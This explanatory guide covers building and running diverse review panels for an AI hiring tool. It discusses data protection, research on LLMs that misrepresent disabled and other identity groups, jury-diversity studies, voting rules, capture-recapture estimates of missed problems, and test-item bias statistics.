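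A candidate's answer about their experience can reveal protected information indirectly. For example, "Has asked for an adjustment to a recorded video interview" usually implies a disability without naming one. The EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that information can qualify for extra protection if someone can infer a sensitive fact from it, so organisers should handle such answers as health data.

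Consent has to be freely given, and people can withdraw it. If candidates can't continue with a form until they state their religion, their consent probably isn't freely given. British law has a separate exception for monitoring equality, but it doesn't cover decisions about particular people. An organiser can use it to check whether the pool includes enough Black candidates, but needs another legal basis to use a candidate's ethnicity in choosing members.

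Organisers should collect as little information about candidates as possible. They might record only that a candidate meets the video interview criterion, without naming the disability, and delete unsuccessful candidates' answers once they no longer need them. They should also be careful about what they publish, because a report that lists one Deaf member, one woman over 50 and one recent immigrant may identify all three to anyone who knows the panel.

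### The NIST framework

American organisers who want official support for a diverse panel can cite NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide from a US government standards agency. It recommends that a diverse team inform decisions about AI risk, and its description of diversity includes demographics as well as disciplines, experience and expertise.

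This wording may not last, because the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework, and NIST says it is revising the text. Organisers can still cite the 2023 version but should identify it as such. The framework does not override discrimination law, so it could never have justified reserving a paid seat by race. The practical argument for a varied panel does not depend on the framework, since people who have used the tool will have the same knowledge whatever NIST publishes.

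### Seats that stay empty

Some seats will stay empty even after a careful search. The Deaf job seeker may find a full-time job, or perhaps nobody with a career gap wants to discuss it with an employer. A language model is a tempting substitute because it can produce an answer for any missing member within seconds.

Phutane and Vashistha tested how well eight models, four American and four Indian, matched disabled people's judgements of ableism, meaning prejudice against disabled people. The models and participants rated the ableism of 100 English social media comments, 85 of them ableist and 15 not, on a scale from 0 to 10. The table shows the average ratings.

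| Rater | Ableist comments | Other comments |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled people in the US | 6.47 | 1.12 |
| Disabled people in India | 6.97 | 2.43 |
| Gemini (US) | 9.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4 (US) | 8.98 | 0.78 |
| Claude (US) | 8.32 | 0.87 |
| Llama (US) | 7.61 | 0.70 |
| Nanda (India) | 7.04 | 2.29 |
| Gajendra (India) | 6.98 | 3.91 |
| Krutrim (India) | 6.37 | 0.13 |
| Airavata (India) | 4.01 | 1.18 |

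The American models rated the ableist comments more severely than disabled people in either country did. Phutane and Vashistha conclude that the Indian models underrated harm, but on this measure only Krutrim and Airavata clearly did. Nanda's average ratings almost matched the Indian participants', so an organiser looking only at this table might think Nanda could replace an Indian panel member.

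A matching average can hide poor reasoning. Gajendra also came close to the Indian average for ableist comments, but it misinterpreted the question "Why can't you take a sitting job?" Its explanation was that the comment implied disabled people could not do tasks that require sitting. The comment is ableist because it dismisses conditions such as chronic pain, which can make desk work difficult too. A panel that relied on Gajendra's explanation would try to fix the wrong problem.

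The two groups of participants also disagreed with each other. "It's amazing how positive you are!" averaged 5.28 among Americans, many of whom found it patronising, and 1.63 among Indians, who tended to see it as encouragement. "Are you sure your partner loves you?" averaged 0.67 among Americans, who thought it was rude to anyone, and 8.13 among Indians, one of whom said it could make people fear that a partner stayed out of pity. Only three to five people rated each comment, so these averages are imprecise. But given such differences, an instruction to answer "as a disabled person" is too vague.

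Mentioning India in the instructions did not significantly change most models' ratings. Nanda's average for ableist comments fell from 7.04 to 6.71, slightly further from the Indian participants' ratings. Translating the comments into Hindi had a bigger effect. American models rated "What is wrong with you?" 8.32 for toxicity on average in English and 3.17 in Hindi, while Indian participants' ratings were similar in both languages overall. An organiser who used an American model in place of a Hindi-speaking member could therefore miss harmful comments that the model would have rated as more toxic in English.

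*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2025) gives a plausible explanation for why models imitate some groups badly. Training text seldom records who wrote it, so a model learns what people write about blind people, much of it by sighted authors, and may repeat this when told to answer as a blind person. Training also rewards the most likely answer, which tends to remove differences within a group.

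They tested both predictions with four models and 3,200 people, covering 16 identities. The models' answers often resembled outsiders' ideas of a group more than its members' own answers, and varied less than real people's. Using names associated with a group instead of labels such as "Black woman", and making the output more random, reduced these problems but did not remove them.

Newer models may imitate people better than the models in these two studies. But even GPT-5, in Li and colleagues' study, did best when it was given some of a person's earlier ratings, and the organisers have no such ratings from people they could not recruit.

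A model can still help prepare the review. The organisers could ask one to list questions that a Deaf applicant might raise, then give the list to the engineers and, if possible, to a Deaf reader outside the panel. They should label these questions as machine-written and give the model no vote. The seat should stay empty in the coverage table. If the missing experience is essential, as Deaf applicants' experience is when reviewing speech scoring, the panel should postpone that part of the review until it finds someone with that experience.

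## Running the review and checking what the panel missed

How the organisers run the hiring panel's meetings also matters, because a well-chosen member adds little if she never gets to speak or if a vote discards what she says. Most of the evidence on this comes from juries and other small discussion groups, because researchers can give many groups the same task and change only who is in them.

### What changed on mixed juries

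*On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making* (Sommers, 2006) compared 29 six-person mock juries in Michigan. Fifteen had four White members and two Black members, and the other 14 were all White. Most participants were on jury duty at a county courthouse. They watched a 30-minute video summary of a Black man's trial for sexual assault, voted privately, then had an hour to agree on a verdict.

| Average per jury | Mixed | All White |
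|---|---|---|
| Minutes of discussion | 50.7 | 38.5 |
| Case facts discussed, out of 46 | 30.5 | 25.9 |
| Factual errors | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Issues related to race | 3.8 | 2.1 |

White jurors supplied most of the extra facts, although Black jurors raised more of the issues related to race. White jurors on mixed juries each introduced 5.3 facts on average, compared with 4.3 for White jurors on all-White juries and 4.7 for Black jurors. White jurors on mixed juries also made fewer errors than those on all-White juries. Some of the difference appeared before anyone had spoken, when 51% of White jurors on all-White juries voted guilty in private, compared with 34% of those on mixed juries.

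Sommers suggests that sitting with Black jurors made White jurors more concerned about prejudice and therefore more careful, though the experiment did not measure this. If so, a member can improve a fairness panel without saying anything new, and counting each person's contributions will understate the effect of the panel's composition.

Mixed juries were also more willing to discuss racism. Someone brought it up on five all-White juries, and every time another juror objected that it was not relevant. Jurors made that objection on only two of the nine mixed juries where racism came up.

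Half of the juries had answered questions about racism in the legal system before the video. This reduced private guilty votes from 47% to 34% but had no reliable effect on what the juries discussed. The Google panel's written prompts might likewise change members' opinions without widening the discussion, although the panel used them during the discussion itself.

The experiment used a single trial, and the people who coded the videos could see which juries were mixed. It also can't show whether mixed juries reach better verdicts, because only one jury convicted.

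*The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials* (Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, 2012) provides some evidence on verdicts from more than 700 real felony trials in two Florida counties. The pool of people called for jury duty changed from day to day, largely by chance, and some pools had no Black members. Juries drawn from those pools convicted 81% of Black defendants and 66% of White defendants. When the pool had at least one Black member, the rates were 71% and 73%.

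Black members of the pool did not always serve on the jury, so the change may partly reflect which White jurors the lawyers rejected. We also can't tell from court records which verdicts were correct. But differences in the strength of the evidence are unlikely to explain the gap, since chance largely determined which defendants faced an all-White pool.

A better discussion does not always lead to a better decision. In an article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Bergold describes an experiment with Kovera in which 433 Black and White people served on mock juries that saw either a strong or a weak case against the defendant. The more diverse juries analysed the evidence at a more advanced level, but they were no better at telling the strong case from the weak one, because all the juries gave verdicts that fitted the evidence. Likewise, when a fault is obvious, a more diverse fairness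 panel may discuss it better but be no more likely to identify it.

### Changing minds without changing the verdict

Karpowitz, Mendelberg and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Racial Diversity in Citizen Decision-Making Bodies*, analysed a much larger experiment, with 2,694 people on 449 mock juries. Each jury had to agree unanimously on how severely to punish a company that had injured someone. People of colour tended to favour harsher punishments.

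The Journal of Politics blog's *Is diversifying groups enough for minority views to shape decisions?* reports on jurors who recorded their opinions privately after a first round of discussion. Both White jurors and jurors of colour wanted harsher punishments when their jury had more people of colour, but the verdicts of these juries were no harsher. Jurors whose views were far from the rest of the jury's had less influence on the verdict, and this disadvantage was about 50% larger for jurors of colour than for White jurors.

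A unanimous vote therefore does not guarantee that everyone had equal influence. A panel's final statement may also not show that some members changed their opinions. Organisers can look for such changes by asking members to write down their judgements again, privately, after the discussion, then comparing them with what the panel agreed.

### The voting rule and who speaks

The voting rule can affect a discussion before anyone votes. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) put 470 people into 94 groups of five. Each group discussed how to redistribute money that its members would earn in a later task. They randomly assigned the number of women in each group and whether it would decide by majority or unanimously, then measured how long each person spoke. An equal share would be 20% of the group's speaking time per person.

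| Women in the group | Majority rule: each woman | Majority rule: each man | Unanimous rule: each woman | Unanimous rule: each man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 21.8% | 17.9% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 22.2% | 17.6% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 25.5% | 17.3% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 20.4% | 18.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

Under majority rule, a lone woman spoke much less than the men around her, and women spoke as much as men only when there were four of them. Under unanimous rule, a lone woman spoke nearly as much as each man. The researchers think a group that needs everyone's vote expects to hear from everyone. The rule also encouraged lone men to speak, and they took 29% of the conversation. Unanimity is therefore a good way to protect a few women among many men, but it works poorly when women are the majority.

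Speaking time mattered because group members tended to name the people who spoke most as the most influential. Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant, in *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, also found that when groups had few women and decided by majority vote, women faced more hostile interruptions than supportive ones. The women then saw themselves as less influential, and so did others in the group.

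Each figure in the table comes from only six to ten groups, so small differences between rows mean little. All the participants were White, and the topic may have affected the results, since people often see politics as a male subject. Some people see software that way too, so a panel of two women and seven men that decides by majority should expect a similar problem.

### Tokenism and what reduces it

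Tokenism means giving someone from an underrepresented group a seat mainly for appearance, with little influence. A lone member is especially at risk because nobody else may support an objection that only she understands. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people often repeated a group's obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. They did so only about a quarter as often when one other person gave the right answer.

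Sommers put two Black jurors on each mixed jury for this reason, so the results may not apply to panels with only one Black member. A second member doesn't guarantee equality either. In Karpowitz and colleagues' groups, adding a second woman under majority rule raised each woman's share from 13.0% to 16.6%, while changing the rule to unanimity raised a lone woman's share to 17.9%. In the dementia guideline experiment, patient representatives held half the seats but spoke only 14% of the words.

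Being outnumbered also harms some members more than others. Lone men did well in the redistribution experiment, and the hiring panel's only lawyer will probably do well too, since the others will expect a lawyer to know the answers. If the panel has room for a second member from only one group, a lone Deaf member or rejected applicant will usually need that support more than the lawyer will.

Each member could examine the same outputs alone and write down every problem, with reasons, before the panel discusses any of them, because nobody can interrupt a written judgement. This works best before the members have met. White jurors in Michigan voted differently on mixed juries even before any discussion, so people who have seen the rest of the panel may already have adjusted their opinions.

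A facilitator can then make sure the panel discusses what people wrote. She might read out the problems without saying who wrote them, starting with those only one person raised, and ask the lawyer to speak last on questions that aren't legal. She can also time how long each person speaks and tell the panel at the break if two people have done most of the talking. She should avoid turning to the Deaf engineer only when deafness comes up, which would repeat the mistake of the conference moderator who asked speakers of colour only about race.

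These measures are sensible, but the jury and redistribution experiments did not test them. In the redistribution experiment, staff read the instructions and then left the groups to run themselves, so the results don't show whether a good facilitator would have closed the gap under majority rule.

### Two flags out of nine

Suppose the hiring tool sends a rejected applicant the automatic feedback "Practise speaking more clearly." Of the nine panel members who read it, only the two Deaf members flag it as harmful.

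| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | The feedback passes by 7 votes to 2 |
| Any vote | The feedback fails |
| Report by group | Two of two Deaf members flagged it, and none of seven hearing members did |

The majority vote would hide a serious objection. The any-vote rule would catch it, but would give the same result if one tired member had misread the sentence. With the report by group, the engineers would know where to look and could check whether the tool sends this advice to Deaf applicants more often than to others.

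Patterns like this can also arise by chance. There are 36 ways to choose two people from nine, so if two members flagged an output at random, they would be the two Deaf members one time in 36. If the panel reviewed several hundred outputs, a few would probably show this pattern by chance. The members' written reasons are therefore more useful than the count. If both members independently explain that the tool has confused a Deaf accent with poor communication, they have probably found a real problem.

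### The cost of listening to every objection

A rule that catches more faults also produces more false alarms. Suppose each member wrongly flags 5% of harmless emails, independently of the others. With nine members, the chance that at least one of them flags a harmless email is:

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^9 \approx 37\%$$

Suppose also that only the two Deaf members can notice a certain fault, and that each notices it half the time. The table compares four rules for sending an email to someone for a second look. The last column excludes flags raised by chance by members who did not notice the fault.

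| Who must flag the email | False alarms per 1,000 harmless emails | Chance of catching the fault |
|---|---|---|
| At least five members | Almost none | 0% |
| At least two members | 71 | 25% |
| At least one member | 370 | 75% |
| At least one Deaf member | 98 | 75% |

At five minutes each, the 370 false alarms would take about 31 hours to check. Relying only on the Deaf members' flags would catch the fault just as often and take about eight hours. But that rule works only if the organisers know in advance which members are likely to notice the fault, and it would miss anything that only the forklift driver could see. A reasonable compromise is to check every flag when the panel reviews a few dozen outputs, and to use narrower rules when raters have thousands to review.

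A flag from any rule should lead to a second look, not an automatic failure. The panel can then give its recommendation and describe the remaining objections to the people who decide what to do with the tool. An objection spread thinly across the panel may call for clearer wording, while one concentrated in a single group may call for a new test. Members of the same group may also disagree, as DisaBench's disabled annotators often did, so "Deaf members objected" is accurate only if both Deaf members did.

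Another drawback of preserving disagreement is that a company can pick the opinion it likes best. If a report lists nine views and recommends nothing, the company can fairly claim that some of the panel supported whatever it does next. Panels should therefore make a recommendation and record how many members disagreed and why.

### Problems that only one member raised

The written notes also let organisers check how much each person added. Suppose the notes contain 25 different problems, and 11 of them each appear in only one person's notes. The organisers can ask engineers or outside specialists to check these 11. If eight are real, the panel would have missed each of those eight without the member who noted it.

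The total number of problems a member raises can be a misleading measure of how much they add to the panel. The psychologist might raise nine problems, eight of which someone else also noticed, while the driver might raise four, three of which no one else noticed. If all of these are real, the panel would have missed three problems without the driver and only one without the psychologist.

Organisers should not use the count to decide who sits on the next panel, because one review is a small sample and a second reader who confirms other people's findings is useful. The count also leaves out any effect a member has on how carefully the others work, an effect that was large in Sommers's experiment.

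If many of the problems were each found by only one panelist, the panel may have missed a lot. When most discoveries depend on one person happening to notice something, other problems have probably gone unnoticed. But specialists whose expertise overlaps little would also find many problems that no one else on the panel found, even if each had been thorough, so counting these problems cannot distinguish the two cases.

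### Estimating what everyone missed

To estimate the number of fish in a lake, ecologists catch some, mark them and put them back. Later they catch a second batch and count how many have marks. If half of the second batch has marks, the first catch probably contained about half of the fish in the lake. Software engineers have used the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many faults remain in a program after people have inspected it.

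To use it on a panel, the organisers split the members into two halves that work separately. Suppose one half finds 20 problems, the other finds 15, and 10 problems appear on both lists. The first half found 10 of the second half's 15 problems, or two-thirds. If it found two-thirds of all problems, its 20 are two-thirds of 30. In general:

$$N = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m} = \frac{20 \times 15}{10} = 30$$

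Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers each half found, and $m$ is the number both found. The two halves found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different problems, so the method suggests that about five remain.

The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. A standard approximation gives a range of about 25 to 36 problems in total. The estimate also depends on how the organisers decide whether two descriptions refer to the same problem. If they found only eight matches instead of ten, it would rise to 37.5.

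A bigger difficulty is that the method assumes every problem is equally likely to be found by both halves. Choosing a panel for non-overlapping expertise deliberately breaks this assumption. Suppose the tool has 25 legal problems and 25 usability problems. Half the panel are lawyers, who find 20 of the legal problems and five of the usability problems. The other half are user researchers, who do the reverse. If the overlap within each type is what chance would produce, both halves find the same four legal problems and the same four usability problems.

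Each half of the panel found 25 problems, including eight that both found, so the estimated total is 25 × 25 / 8, or about 78. The panel found 42 of the 50 problems, so the organisers would think it had missed 36 when it had missed only eight.

The error can also go the other way. Suppose instead that 25 of the problems are obvious and 25 are obscure, and that each half of the panel finds 20 of the obvious ones and five of the obscure ones. The two halves would then share about 17 problems, mostly obvious, and the estimate would be 25 × 25 / 17, or about 37. The panel would have found 33, so the organisers would think they had missed four when they had missed 17.

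Sorting the problems by type before estimating can correct for differences in expertise. The lawyers found 20 of the legal problems, the user researchers found five, and four were on both lists. The estimate is therefore 20 × 5 / 4 = 25, which is correct. The estimate for the usability problems is also 25. The correction works here because, within each type, every problem is equally easy for a given half of the panel to find. This will be only roughly true on a real panel.

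Another option is to give each half a similar mix of members, such as one Deaf person and one rejected applicant in each, but this works only for kinds of expertise that at least two members share. Neither solution helps with problems that nobody on the panel can see. If no member has a foreign qualification, both halves will miss the same faults in how the tool reads foreign qualifications, and the estimate will not include them. It is safest to use the method only to decide whether another round of review is worthwhile, and never to publish the result as the number of faults left in the system.

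### What educational tests show about reviewers' flags

Organisers can also wait for data on how the system treats people and compare it with what the panel flagged. Publishers of educational tests have done this for decades. Many ask a panel to check new questions for content that might offend or disadvantage a group, then test the questions on students.

The usual statistical evidence is differential item functioning, which Briggs, in *Differential Item Functioning*, calls necessary but not sufficient for bias in a question. Testing for it means comparing students from two groups who have the same overall score. Suppose 80% of boys and 60% of girls who scored 30 out of 40 answered a certain question correctly. The odds of a correct answer were 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 for boys and 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 for girls, so the odds ratio is about 2.7, where 1 would mean no difference.

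The Mantel-Haenszel procedure combines such comparisons across all the score levels:

$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_k A_k D_k / N_k}{\sum_k B_k C_k / N_k}$$

Among the $N_k$ students at score level $k$, $A_k$ boys and $C_k$ girls answered correctly, while $B_k$ boys and $D_k$ girls did not. A result far from 1 is a reason to look at the question again, but it doesn't prove bias, because a question may measure a relevant skill that one group has learned better. The method can also miss bias because it relies on the overall score. If every question were equally unfair to girls, their overall scores would be too low and no single question would stand out.

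Reviewers' flags have not matched these statistics well. In a comparison published in 1980, reviewers and a statistical procedure each flagged questions in an elementary school test as biased, with little agreement between the two lists.

In one study in *The detection and influence of problematic item content in ability tests* (Grand, Golubovich and colleagues, 2013), students tried to identify insensitive test questions. Their demographic characteristics made a small difference to how well they did, but other individual differences predicted it better. In a second study, insensitive questions did not put either sex at a statistical disadvantage or make test takers react more negatively to the test.

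Reviewers appear much more accurate when they are judged against a set of known flaws. *Evaluating the accuracy of judgments obtained from item review committees* reports that reviewers classified questions correctly 83% to 94% of the time, and recognised cultural flaws more accurately than technical ones. The task helps explain this accuracy, because the researchers had decided in advance which questions had flaws. Reviewers had to recognise a type of content rather than predict which questions a group would find harder.

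The two kinds of evidence therefore reveal different problems. A maths question about a yacht race may annoy students who have never sailed, yet be no harder for them. Another question may put a group at a disadvantage for reasons that no reader notices. A panel's approval is poor evidence of equal error rates, which are themselves poor evidence that nothing in the output is insulting.

Test publishers can get around this by using panels twice. Lin and Steedle's *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* describes how ACT, which makes an American college admissions test, has questions reviewed for bias before trying them out on students. A diverse panel then examines any questions that the statistics flag. The second review is easier because the panel already knows there is a difference and only has to explain it. The Google panel did a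 similar job when it interpreted the StylEx findings.

The same approach would work for the hiring tool. The organisers could list every feature the panel reviewed and note which ones raised concerns, then compare rejection rates between groups of applicants with similar qualifications.

| | The data show a gap | The data show no gap |
|---|---|---|
| The panel raised a concern | Probably a real problem | Check whether the concern was about error rates or something else |
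| The panel raised no concern | The panel missed it, so ask who could have noticed | No evidence of a problem for the groups in the data |

The bottom-left box is the most useful for choosing the next panel. If the data show that the tool marks down people who trained abroad and nobody on the panel mentioned it, the organisers should add a question to the coverage table and recruit someone who can answer it. But the data have gaps too. An employer may not record disability, and measures of qualifications may be biased in the same way as the tool.

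### What to publish about the panel

Readers of a panel's findings need to know who was on it and how it worked. A useful model is ACCORD, a 35-item checklist published in 2024 for health researchers who use expert panels to reach consensus. It lists what they should report, including how they chose and recruited members, who made the choice, how many people took part at each stage, what role patients or the public had, how they defined agreement, and any payments or conflicts of interest.

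A fairness panel should also report the questions that none of its members were equipped to answer. Developers of automated tests often leave out this kind of information. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 sets of safety tests for AI systems and found that only 72 explicitly stated which risks they covered. It recommends that developers document known blind spots from the start, so that people do not mistake a good score for a full safety assessment. The simplest way for the hiring panel to do this is to publish its coverage table with the empty rows included.

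Being open about the panel's composition can expose its members. The organisers can list professional expertise, identities and lived experience separately, so that readers can't combine them into a description of one person. They can write "the panel included people the tool had rejected" without saying how many or linking the rejection to anyone's age or job. An independent auditor could check the full details in confidence.

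Reporting votes by group can reveal how individuals voted. If a report says that both Deaf members flagged the feedback email, anyone who knows who they are also knows how each of them voted. The engineers may need the breakdown, but the public usually needs only the objection and the reasons for it. The organisers could publish that some members thought the email penalised Deaf speech, and include the breakdown only if both Deaf members agree. Each member should see how the report describes them, and have time to ask for changes, before the company receives a copy.
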